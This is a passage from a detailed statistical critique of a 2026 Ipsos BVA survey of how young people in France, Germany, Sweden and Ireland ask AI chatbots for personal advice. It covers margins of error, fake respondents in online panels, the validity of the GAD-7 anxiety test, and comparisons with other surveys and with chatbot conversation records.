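The 2% who would feel lonelier are about 17 people. Even if all of them are personal users, they are only about 4% of that group, although 15% of the group say that AI is totally a friend. With so few expecting to feel lonelier, it is hard to say that personal users as a whole are strongly attached to AI.

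However, the 2% probably understates attachment. The percentages add up to 100, so respondents seem to have had to choose a single reaction, and someone who would feel both lonelier and disappointed may have chosen disappointment. The "lonelier" answer also applies only to people who often talk to AI when things are bad. And respondents may not know how they would feel about a loss they have never experienced.

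Personal users expect to be affected more than other users. The firm counts the last three reactions in the table as real consequences, and 42% of personal users chose one of them. The share works out at about 13% among users who don't use AI for personal matters, and it is 44% among screen-positive AI users.

This could be a sign of emotional dependence, but it could also reflect reliance on AI for schoolwork. People who report more uses of AI have more to lose, and the most common of the three reactions is about things becoming less easy. The published results don't show what share of personal users reported disappointment, stress or loneliness, which would help most in telling these explanations apart.

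Hoibian came closer to measuring attachment by asking people how much these relationships matter to them. Of those with an AI friend, 39% said the relationship matters a lot, as did 54% of those with an AI lover. These figures cover people aged 15 and over, so they may not hold for teenagers. But they suggest that a sizeable minority of people who see AI as a friend feel attached to it.

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Hoibian compares the bond to a small child's love for a soft toy, which can be strong even though the child knows the toy isn't alive. CIANum, a French advisory body on AI and digital technology, describes emotional attachment to generative AI as a "one-sided projection". So writing "just a robot" or ticking "friend" doesn't necessarily show whether a respondent is attached to the chatbot.

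## How far can the numbers be trusted?

The survey is good evidence that asking AI for personal advice is common among young people in all four countries, and that it is more common in Germany and Ireland than in France. It is much weaker evidence about small groups, rare answers and differences of a few percentage points, where chance matters more. Some respondents may also not have answered honestly, and Ipsos BVA measured anxiety with a screening test that flags many people who have no anxiety disorder.

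### The panel and the quotas

People often join an online access panel after seeing an advertisement. They give details such as their age and region, and earn small rewards for the surveys they complete. When a client orders a survey, the polling firm invites members who fit and turns people away once the quota for their group, such as residents of the Paris region, is full.

Young people who fill in online questionnaires for rewards may like being online more than others do and be quicker to try a chatbot, which quotas can't correct for. That would make the 48% too high, but Ipsos BVA has published nothing that shows by how much.

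The slide report doesn't explain how Ipsos BVA recruited its respondents under 18. Polling firms usually reach minors through a parent on their adult panel, who receives the invitation, gives consent and hands over the phone or computer. If Ipsos BVA used this method, some of the youngest may have answered with a parent in the room. A parent's presence may have raised the shares of 11- and 12-year-olds who said they feel good in their daily lives (98%) and find it easy to talk to their parents about their problems (85%). It may also have made children reluctant to admit asking a chatbot about family quarrels, so personal use among the youngest could be higher than reported.

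This could also affect the results by age. Personal use and anxiety both jump between ages 15–16 and 17–18, and the average number of AI uses rises from 6.9 to 8.8. Changes in life at that age may explain part of the jump, but some of it may come from franker answers if that is also roughly when respondents begin to answer privately from their own accounts.

### Margins of error

Ipsos BVA warns in its technical note that the results have margins of error, but it doesn't give any. For a random sample, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the result and n is the number of people who answered. For 48% of 1,000 people, that is 3.1 percentage points, so a survey could find 48% by chance if the true figure were anywhere from 45% to 51%.

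| Group | Base | Margin for a result near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents in France, Germany or Sweden | 1,000 each | ±3.1 points |
| All respondents in Ireland | 800 | ±3.5 |
| French AI users | 859 | ±3.3 |
| French personal users | 475 | ±4.5 |
| French respondents scoring 10 or more on the GAD-7 | about 280 | ±5.9 |
| A two-year age band in France | about 130 | ±8.6 |

These margins are only a guide, because the formula assumes random selection, in which the researcher knows each person's chance of being sampled. Nobody knows that for a panel people choose to join. Some pollsters publish a "modeled" margin instead. Change Research's *Youth Voter Poll AAPOR Methodology Statement* (2023) gives one of 3.4%, adjusted for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. That adjustment doesn't account for ways panel members may differ from everyone else. It is safest to treat the margins in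 the table as minimums. A gap smaller than its margin is weak evidence of a difference, and even a larger one could come from how the firm found its respondents.

The 15-point gap in personal use between France and Germany is far too large to be chance. The margin of error for a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Here that is about 4.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 19 points. Sweden's 6-point lead over France only just exceeds its margin of 4.4 points, and the 1-point gap between Germany and Ireland could easily be chance.

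In the survey, personal use was 18 points higher at ages 17–18 than at 15–16. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so use almost certainly rises between those ages, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The small dips between other ages, such as from 56% at 17–18 to 51% at 21–22, could easily be due to chance.

### Why 51% against 49% is a tie

Reuters contrasted the 51% who find it easy to talk to a chatbot with the "only 49%" who say the same of health professionals. The same 1,000 French respondents gave both answers, so the margin of error for comparing two separate samples doesn't apply.

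The gap comes only from respondents who find either AI or a health professional easy, but not both. If 260 out of 1,000 respondents find only AI easy and 240 find only a health professional easy, the gap is 20 people, or 2 points. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √((d − g²)/n), where g is the gap, d is the share of respondents whose two answers differ, and n is the number of respondents.

Ipsos BVA hasn't published d, the share of respondents who answered the two questions differently. If the two answers were unrelated, d would be about 50%, as in the example above, and the margin would be 4.4 points. If people who find one listener easy to talk to tend to find the other easy too, d is smaller. At 30%, the margin would be 3.4 points.

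AI's 2-point lead over health professionals is probably too small to rule out chance. It would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 105 of the 1,000 respondents gave different answers about the two. At least 92 must have done so, because AI leads by 20 points among the 280 or so respondents with high anxiety scores (at least 56 people) and trails by 5 points among the other 720 (at least 36 people). The true number is probably in the hundreds, since it would be strange if nearly everyone who finds a chatbot easy to talk to felt the same about their doctor. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded lead could be anything from 1 to 3 points.

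AI leads health professionals by 14 points in Germany and 11 in Ireland. Both leads are larger than the margin of error, which is at most about 6 points in Germany and 7 in Ireland, however much the answers overlap. Sweden's 6-point lead probably exceeds its margin of error too, so France is the only one of the four countries where AI and health professionals are level.

### Fake and careless answers

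The larger worry about online panels is that some respondents don't answer truthfully. In the United States, Pew Research Center compared three opt-in online samples with three panels recruited at random, checking the answers against reliable government data and other records. It reported the overall result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

The errors were largest among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, opt-in results were wrong by an average of 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over. The randomly recruited panels were wrong by less than 4 points for young adults.

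Many of these errors seem to come from people who say yes to almost anything. Among opt-in respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29, 15% said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% in the random panels. Between 15% and 18% of the same opt-in group claimed to have received three or four different government benefits in the past year, which is true of at most 0.2% of young American adults. The people giving these answers may not be young, since anyone who fills in surveys for money has a reason to claim to belong to whatever group pollsters are looking for.

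Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, used trap questions to try to catch bogus respondents. Of 11,114 Americans surveyed in November 2024, 18% said yes to at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station or using a social network that doesn't exist. Removing them nearly eliminated the habit of saying yes to everything and roughly halved the tendency to pick answers near the top of a list. But pollsters' standard checks, such as flagging people who finish too fast, miss most of these respondents.

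Mercer's sample came from an online marketplace for survey respondents, whereas Ipsos BVA used Ipsos's own panel, whose members the firm can follow from one survey to the next. That probably makes the results more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. YouGov also runs its own panel, and in 2024 it found for the Bible Society, a British charity, that churchgoing was rising. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, church attendance had apparently risen from 4% to 16% in six years, according to Fowle in the magazine Premier Christianity. NatCen, a British research institute, found no such rise in its own long-running survey.

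In 2026 YouGov re-examined the data with better tools. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, it admits that it found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by a few points, and that it hadn't used some of its anti-fraud measures properly. It apologised and said that fewer than 1% of its British panel members now fail its checks. It also explained that fraud does most damage in groups where genuine respondents are scarce, because fraudsters expect more survey invitations there. People aged 11 to 25 may well be such a group.

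According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, the Bible Society spent three months examining the data before publishing but had no access to the systems YouGov used to detect fraud. The CNIL and Groupe VYV may have been in a similar position. The slide report contains no information about checks for fake respondents, although Ipsos BVA may have carried some out.

AI has made it easier to fake survey responses. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, calculates in a *Q&A* of May 2026 that someone running five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI respondents on seven platforms, such as inhumanly regular typing and responses to instructions in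 transparent text that only a machine would read. Depending on the platform, 6% to 41% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, and the samples were small (76 to 205 respondents per platform). The study did not test Ipsos's panel.

In the same study, respondents who failed the tests considered it much more acceptable to use AI to complete surveys than those who passed did, and on the worst platform this difference was enough to distort the average. Fake respondents in the Ipsos BVA sample could similarly make young people look keener on AI than they are.

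Random clicking would make anxiety and personal use of AI appear linked even if they weren't. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 French respondents said they use AI and then clicked at random. About 94 would say yes to at least one of the four personal uses, and about 63 would score 10 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, because random clicks give an average score of 10.5.

| French result | As published or derived | Without 100 random clickers | Without 180 |
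|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-use figure | 48% | 43% | 38% |
| Personal use among those scoring 10 or more | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Personal use among the others | 40% | 37% | 35% |

The last column uses the 18% from Mercer's test, which is probably too pessimistic for a managed panel. Even then, the main findings would hold, although the figures would be lower. More than a third of young people in France would ask AI for personal advice, and anxious respondents would still do so more often than others.

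The figures for rare answers, such as seeing AI as a lover, are much less reliable. Kennedy warns that opt-in polls give poor results for young adults and for uncommon behaviour.

### The wording of the questions

The firm showed respondents a list of 16 uses of AI. Fewer would probably have mentioned their feelings if it had asked an open question, because the list reminds people of conversations they had forgotten, and an item about stress seems ordinary next to items about homework and video games.

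Combining the four personal uses into one figure also increases the effect of mistaken answers. If people who never ask AI for personal advice had a 5% chance of wrongly saying yes to each use, and the mistakes were independent, 19% of them would be counted as personal users. But the people counted in the 48% seem to have said yes to 2.6 of the four uses on average, which is some evidence against errors on that scale, because many accidental answers would bring the average closer to one.

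The lack of a time limit also makes the link with anxiety harder to interpret, because the GAD-7 covers only the previous two weeks. A student who asked ChatGPT about a break-up a year ago and was nervous about exams in January counts as an anxious personal user, although the two may be unrelated.

Comparisons between countries also depend on translation, and only the French questions are public. "Est-ce qu'il t'arrive de…" suggests something that happens from time to time. Someone who has tried it only once would find it easier to say yes to "Do you ever…", the natural English version. A difference like this could account for part of Ireland's lead over France, and the German and Swedish versions may also differ slightly in meaning.

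Young Germans are also about 7 points more likely, on average, to report using AI for things unrelated to personal problems. If this difference comes only from the translation or a greater readiness to say yes, about 7 points of the 15-point gap in personal use could have the same cause. But the whole gap may be real if young Germans do use AI for more things.

Some questions are better designed. Ipsos BVA asked whether respondents find it "easy or not" to talk to each kind of listener. This wording doesn't favour either answer, and it was the same for AI, parents and doctors. Respondents who say yes too readily would raise all these percentages, so the ranking of listeners within a country is more trustworthy than the exact figure for any one of them.

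### What the anxiety test measures

The GAD-7 asks how often, over the last two weeks, a person has been bothered by seven problems, such as feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying, having trouble relaxing and becoming easily annoyed. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 21. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Ipsos BVA says it slightly adapted the wording for young respondents, but it hasn't published its version.

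In France, 35% scored below 5, 37% had mild anxiety, 19% moderate and 9% severe. The firm describes the 28% who scored 10 or more as having a suspected generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry.

| | France | Germany | Sweden | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more | 65% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| Score of 10 or more | 28% | 30% | 34% | 33% |

The share of respondents scoring 10 or more is higher in Sweden and Ireland than in France, by slightly more than chance would explain. Germany's share does not exceed France's by more than chance would explain, although Ipsos BVA titled the slide "an even more worrying situation in the other countries".

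In their infographic, Groupe VYV and CNIL present the 65% as "two thirds show signs of anxiety disorders", under a heading that says young people claim to be well "except when you really measure their anxiety". More than half of that 65% had only mild scores. A respondent can reach the threshold of 5 by saying that five of the seven problems bothered them on "several days" in the past two weeks, which many people could truthfully say in ordinary circumstances. The infographic therefore makes anxiety disorders sound far more common than the test can show. The two organisations, which commissioned the survey, had an interest in drawing attention to young people's mental health.

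The lower threshold is misleading. In the study that introduced the test, *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006), about 44% of patients at 15 American primary care clinics scored 5 or more. But mental health professionals who interviewed 965 of the patients by telephone, without knowing their scores, diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder in only 73, or less than 8%.

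### How many of the 28% have the disorder?

Even a cutoff of 10 produces many false alarms. Spitzer and colleagues found that 89% of patients with the disorder scored 10 or more (the test's sensitivity) and 82% of those without it scored below 10 (its specificity). The study had 73 patients with the disorder and 892 without it, so these rates imply about 65 true positives and 161 false positives. Together they make up 23% of the patients, which matches the share the study reports. Only 29% of those who screened positive had the disorder.

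The same accuracy figures give a rough estimate of the true share with the disorder in France. If that share is p, the share scoring 10 or more should be 0.89p + 0.18(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.28 gives p = 0.10/0.71, or about 14%. For 1,000 young people, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Have the disorder | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 or more | 125 | 155 | 280 |
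| Score below 10 | 15 | 705 | 720 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

So the true rate could be half the published 28%, and more than half of those who screen positive might not have the disorder. The same calculation gives about 17% for Germany, 21% for Ireland and 23% for Sweden.

Chance alone could put the French estimate anywhere from about 10% to 18%. The estimate depends even more on the specificity, which is the share of young people without the disorder who score below 10. If that share is 75% instead of 82%, the estimate drops to about 5%, and if it is 90%, the estimate rises to 23%.

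The French results by age suggest that the original figures don't fit the youngest respondents. With a specificity of 82%, at least 18% of any group should score 10 or more, even if nobody in it has the disorder. But only 13% of 11- and 12-year-olds and 15% of 13- and 14-year-olds did. The samples are small, but the test probably gives fewer false alarms at that age than it did among Spitzer's patients, whose average age was 47. If so, 14% is too low. Yet it is already far above the 1.6% to 5% that earlier research found in the general population, according to Spitzer and colleagues.

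Someone the test wrongly flags may still be unwell. Spitzer's patients with higher scores functioned worse at work and in their social lives, and two thirds of those scoring 10 or more had had symptoms for at least six months. High scorers often had symptoms of depression too. It is therefore reasonable to say that young people with many symptoms of anxiety are more likely to ask AI for personal advice. But in one slide title, Ipsos BVA describes the same group as "suffering from generalised anxiety", which the test can't establish.

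### Does the test work for teenagers?

Studies of adolescents suggest that the GAD-7 is useful but that the right threshold varies from place to place. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* tested it on a representative sample of people aged 15 to 24 and found that a threshold of 7 best matched diagnostic interviews. At that score, the test detected the disorder in 78% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 81% of those who didn't. Only 6% of those who screened positive had the disorder, because it was rare in the sample.

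In Nepal, the best threshold was also 7, according to *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire*, but the test correctly ruled out the disorder in only 61% of the adolescents who didn't have it. *Validation of brief screening instruments for internalizing and externalizing disorders* puts the best threshold for adolescents in Mozambique at 5. *Psychometric Properties of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder Scale-7 Item (GAD-7)*, based on a very large sample of Chinese adolescents, found the test gives consistent results but called for more studies that compare it with diagnostic interviews.

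All three thresholds checked against interviews are below 10. If the same is true for young Europeans, the threshold Ipsos BVA used would miss more people with the disorder than the 11% it missed in the American clinics, but it would also raise fewer false alarms. Both effects would push the true French rate above 14%. But results from Hong Kong, Nepal and Mozambique may not apply in France, where the language, the adapted wording and young people's readiness to admit to worries all differ. The 28% is best read as the share of young people in France who reported enough anxiety in January 2026 to justify a proper assessment.

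## Do other surveys find the same?

Most other surveys give lower figures than Ipsos BVA's 48% for France and 63% for Germany. When surveys ask young people about emotional or mental health support, usually 12% to 34% say they have turned to a chatbot for it, though fewer than 3% did in one large survey of English schools. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and whom they asked. But the share who said yes to the most similar American question was little more than half the French share, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference.

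### The main surveys

That American question comes from RAND, a research organisation. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said yes. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a similar figure for slightly older Americans. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported Pew's figure of 12% for American teenagers. Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard reported a higher figure in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. Of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had in the past month.

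Two British surveys found very different rates of teenagers using AI for mental health support in the past year. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.7%, using the OxWell Student Survey of English schools. *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works against youth violence, reports 25%.

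Other pollsters asked questions closer to confiding or companionship. The Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag questioned its opinion panel, and NL Times reported the results in English in *Quarter of young Dutch AI-users share more with chatbot than friends, family* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 16 countries. In France, Hoibian counted people who use AI as psychological support, a friend or a lover.

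| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos BVA | France, 1,000 people aged 11–25, online access panel with quotas, January 2026 | Advice on stress, low mood, problems with people or conflicts, at any time | Everyone | 48% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, 1,009 people aged 12–21, panel based on random postal addresses, November 2025 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | Everyone | 19.2% |
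| Rutgers and Harvard | US, 1,500 people aged 18–24 | Mental health support, ever / in the past month | Everyone | 34% / 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US, adults under 30, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice, ever | Everyone | 20% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | England, 24,132 pupils aged about 11–18, answering at school, February–May 2025 | AI as one of many sources of mental health support, past year | Everyone | 2.7% |
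| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales, nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 | AI chatbots for mental health support, past year | Everyone | 25% |
| EenVandaag | Netherlands, about 1,100 opinion panel members aged 16–34 | Discussing personal matters such as dating, social situations and mental health | AI users | 51% |
| Gallup | 16 countries, over 16,000 people aged 15–22, online | Using AI as a companion | All respondents | 33% |
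| Hoibian | France, people under 40 in an online quota sample of 3,000, January 2026 | AI as psychological support, friend or lover | Everyone under 40 | 23% |

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, an academic review by Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), reports an even wider range of estimates, from 3% to 70% of AI users, and gives its own estimate of about 27%. The 3% comes from a study by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional. That figure doesn't directly show how many people had such conversations. The 70% comes from a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions but only 12% had used them for emotional or mental health support.

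The 27% has a similar weakness. It is an average of figures that cover only AI users and figures that cover everyone, whether or not they use AI, such as RAND's earlier figure of 13.1% for all Americans aged 12 to 21. It is therefore only a rough midpoint of the published numbers, and multiplying it by the number of AI users would not give a reliable head count.

### What the researchers counted

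Comparing the two French surveys is the best test of how much the definition matters, because both took place online in January 2026 with quota samples. Hoibian's figure for ages 15 to 24 is 22%, while averaging Ipsos BVA's results for the same ages gives about 52%.

Nearly all of it disappears when the definitions are brought closer together. Among Ipsos BVA's 475 French personal users, 54% sometimes regard AI as a friend. That is about 257 people, or 26% of all 1,000 respondents. Adding those who see AI as a psychologist or lover but never as a friend would raise the figure somewhat. Even so, the two surveys roughly agree on how many young people in France have something like a relationship with a chatbot, and they differ on the 48% because asking for advice is so much more common. (Since both samples came from the internet, they could also share the same bias.)

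Gallup found the same gap within a single survey, where 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults use AI for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of adult internet users had had any significant emotional or social interaction with AI, including role-play.

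A YouGov finding is also close to the 17% of young French people who say they turn to AI to talk about things they tell no one else. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 23% of people under 30 in the YouGov data have told a chatbot a secret they never shared with friends, family or a partner. The French figure is a minimum, so the two are consistent.

The 2.7% from English schools is the hardest figure to reconcile with the rest. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that the framing of the question may explain it. Most researchers ask what people use AI for and list mental health among other uses. The OxWell survey instead asked pupils what mental health support they had accessed, and listed AI alongside options ranging from information websites to specialist services. A 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a test may not have counted that as accessing support.

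Framing probably isn't enough to explain the ninefold gap between OxWell and the Youth Endowment Fund, which also asked about mental health support and the past year. Age can't fully explain it either. More than half of the OxWell pupils were in the 11-to-14 stage of school, but even if all 662 users had been in the older stages, they would make up only about 6% of the pupils there. The OxWell schools were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and took part early in 2025, when fewer people used chatbots this way. The charity asked specifically about online support, and 53% of its respondents reported some form of it, so many must have understood "support" broadly. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

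RAND's question allows a closer comparison with France. Among French respondents, 35% ask AI for advice when stressed and 32% when sad, angry or feeling bad mentally. The share who do at least one of these must be between 35% and 48%. RAND's figure for roughly the same behavior among Americans is 19.2%.

Part of that gap comes from lower chatbot use in the United States. McBain and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of teenagers had ever used a chatbot, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a similar level in October 2026. In France, 86% of young people use AI. If as many young Americans did, and the same proportion of users asked for this kind of advice, the 19% would rise to about 26%, which would still leave a gap of at least 9 points. Young French people may be readier to ask, or the list of 16 uses may have prompted more people to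 say yes than RAND's single question did. A gap of that size could also come from the difference between an opt-in panel and a randomly recruited one.

### How much the base changes the figure

The Dutch figure of 51% looks higher than the French 48%, but EenVandaag's percentage covers only people who use AI. To convert it, multiply by the share who do, which was 86% of the panel members questioned:

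0.51 × 0.86 = 0.44

So about 44% of all Dutch respondents discuss personal matters with a chatbot, 4 points below the French 48%. Among AI users only, the French figure becomes 55%. France is slightly ahead on either base, and the Netherlands appears ahead only when its share of AI users is compared with France's share of all respondents.

Counting only people who use AI raises the share more where fewer people use it. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and that 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice. That 10% is about 20% of chatbot users.

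| | Share who use AI | Personal or emotional use, of everyone | Personal or emotional use, of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, ages 11–25 | 86% | 48% | 55% |
| Netherlands, ages 16–34 | 86% | 44% | 51% |
| US, all adults | 49% | 10% | 20% |

O'Sullivan says that 49% of American adults use chatbots, and introduces the next figure, 10% of all adults, with the words "of these". Taken literally, those words would mean 10% of chatbot users, or about 5% of adults, which is half the real share.

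Some surveys report percentages of an even narrower group. *Youth and AI*, from the American radio station WCBM, describes research by the company Surgo Health in which 12% of young people who had struggled with their mental health used generative AI to discuss it. About half of the sample had struggled, so these users make up about 6% of everyone surveyed, not counting any users in the other half. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to Pew's 12%, which is a share of all teenagers.

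### Frequency, age and date

Asking about the past month instead of a whole lifetime makes fairly little difference, because chatbots are so new. In the Rutgers and Harvard study, 34% had ever used a chatbot for support and 27% had done so in the past month, which is about four in five of those who had ever done so.

Asking about regular use makes a much bigger difference. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found one in three people in Britain had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, a much broader category than the "therapy" in the title. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily.

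The corresponding shares in RAND's survey are even lower. McBain and colleagues found that 43% of those who had asked for mental health advice did so at least monthly, 17% at least weekly and 6% daily or almost daily. These groups make up 8%, 3% and 1% of all respondents.

In France, by contrast, 28% of young people say they talk to AI about their personal lives at least weekly and 14% daily. The share who have ever done this is about three times RAND's (57% against 19%), while the weekly share is nine times as high and the daily share about thirteen times. The French question is broader than RAND's, which should raise all three figures, but it isn't obvious why it should raise the daily figure most. One possible reason is careless answering, because the published French scale starts with "several times a day" and bogus respondents in opt-in polls tend to pick answers near the top of a list.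 Neither survey has the evidence to test that explanation.

Among young people, this use of chatbots rises with age in every survey. In RAND's sample, before weighting, about 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked for mental health advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 25% of those aged 18 to 21. Pew's figures are 12% for teenagers and 20% for adults under 30. A survey that starts at 18 will therefore tend to give a higher figure than one that starts at 11. The Rutgers and Harvard result is less impressive beside the French one for this reason, because Ipsos BVA's figures for roughly the same ages, 18 to 24, average about 55%.

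The findings on gender are less consistent. French boys and girls are about equally likely to ask AI for personal advice. In RAND's survey, 25% of girls and young women had asked for mental health advice, and their odds of having done so were about twice those of boys and young men after adjustment for age and other traits. However, RAND asked only about feelings, while two of the four uses in the French survey concern quarrels and problems with other people.

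The date of a survey also matters, because use is growing. RAND's first survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, put use at 13.1% in February and March 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 19.2% that November and describes the change as a rise of more than 40% in a year, though the surveys were only eight or nine months apart.

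The increase of 6 points is about twice what chance alone would normally produce in samples of this size. But the first survey drew on two panels and the second on one, and the second survey's question appears to have added "stressed" to the list of feelings. Stress is the most common of the four personal uses in France, so adding the word could account for some of the increase. Use has probably risen, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

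### Checked and unchecked respondents

Bodner and colleagues also compared surveys by whether they verified respondents' identity. Five that did averaged 19%, while fourteen online polls that didn't, or whose reports left it unclear, averaged 35.8%.

The 19% average depends heavily on one small group. The five results were 47%, 16%, 15%, 12% and 5%, and the 47% came from only 107 people. Without that group, the average falls to 12% and the gap with the fourteen other polls widens. Those fourteen include an Indian poll of 506 people in which 88% of students turned to AI for support in times of stress. They also differ from the checked surveys in topic, country and age, so weak identity checks can't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the one in Pew's tests of opt-in samples, and it is another reason to suspect that the French 48% is somewhat too high.

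Results from small student samples can depend heavily on who is in them. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of first-year applied psychology students had some experience of using chatbots for mental health support, compared with 5% in an American study of 428 students in early 2024. Chatbots had become more popular between the two studies, and psychology students are unusually interested in mental health, so either or both could have raised the figure.

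### Is Germany really ahead of France?

None of these surveys repeats Ipsos BVA's question in Germany, Sweden or Ireland, so only Ipsos BVA's results support the order of the four countries. The Netherlands borders Germany, but its figure, 44% of all respondents, is close to the French result and well below the German one. This comparison is of some help, but EenVandaag's respondents were older, and a different question could easily move the figure by several points.

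Surveys covering more countries give conflicting hints about Ireland and don't settle where it should stand. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found high enthusiasm for AI emotional support and high adoption in the UK and the United States. That would fit a high Irish figure if Ireland resembles other English-speaking countries. But according to Gault, Gallup found the least interest in AI among young people in the United States, Canada and the UK, where only 20% use it daily, compared with about 35% in Italy and Japan and almost 40% in Brazil. The two findings could both be right, because the first survey covered emotional support among adults of various ages, while Gallup's covered any use by young people.

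The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026), published on 10 July, invited people aged 13 to 25 across the EU to answer anonymous questions about how they use and trust chatbots for emotional support and life advice. The researchers also want to know how this could affect relationships between children and parents. They collected answers until 15 October.

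The study is better suited to the questions Ipsos BVA asked only in France, such as why young people turn to AI and how far they trust it. It can't give a better estimate than the 48%, because only people who had already used a chatbot could take part. It was also open to anyone of the right age in that group through a public link, so those with strong feelings about the subject were probably the most likely to respond.

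### What records of conversations show

Companies and researchers can also study the messages people type, which doesn't rely on people's memory or honesty. This method gives far smaller numbers than surveys do. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%.

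Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used newer data, a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A program then picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which someone asked what they should do in their own life, and 12% of those were about relationships.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its strict count included only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while its loose count included any that touched on mental health.

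| Records | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| 639,000 Claude conversations | Any personal guidance | 6% |
| 639,000 Claude conversations | Guidance on relationships | 0.7% |
| 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations | Seeking help with a psychological problem | 0.21% |
| 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations | Any mental health content | 4.90% |

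The loose count is 23 times the strict one for the same conversations, and it may include many errors. When the researchers checked their program against human readers, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that had nothing to do with mental health. At that rate, it would have raised about 31,000 false alarms in the full collection, but it flagged only 30,394 conversations in total. Either the true error rate there was lower, or almost everything the program flagged was a false alarm.

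Anthropic warns of a related problem in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A model that has to classify every conversation will produce an answer even when a conversation contains almost no evidence either way. Anthropic also filed each request for guidance under its most prominent topic, so someone asking about stress could have ended up under health or career. A student who mentions feeling hopeless halfway through an essay may not appear under personal guidance.

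Even if the labels were perfect, these percentages wouldn't contradict the surveys, because they are shares of conversations, while the surveys report shares of people. Suppose 100 people each have 200 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 48 of them have six personal conversations each. Then 48% of the people have confided in the chatbot, but only 288 of the 20,000 conversations, or 1.4%, are personal.

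If a share q of conversations is personal, and everyone is equally likely to have one, a person's chance of having at least one in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With Anthropic's figure of 0.7% for relationships, that chance reaches 50% after 100 conversations. In reality some people confide often and others never do, so the share of people who have had such a conversation would be lower than the formula gives.

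The French figures for daily use are harder to reconcile with the records. If 16% of AI users have a personal conversation every day, 100 users have at least 16 such conversations a day. Those would make up 6% of the total only if the 100 users had about 270 conversations a day, or nearly three each, and 2% only if they had eight each. Yet only 27% of young French AI users use it daily for school or work, and 17% for leisure. Either young French users confide in AI far more than the average user of ChatGPT or Claude, or some of them overstate how often they do it.

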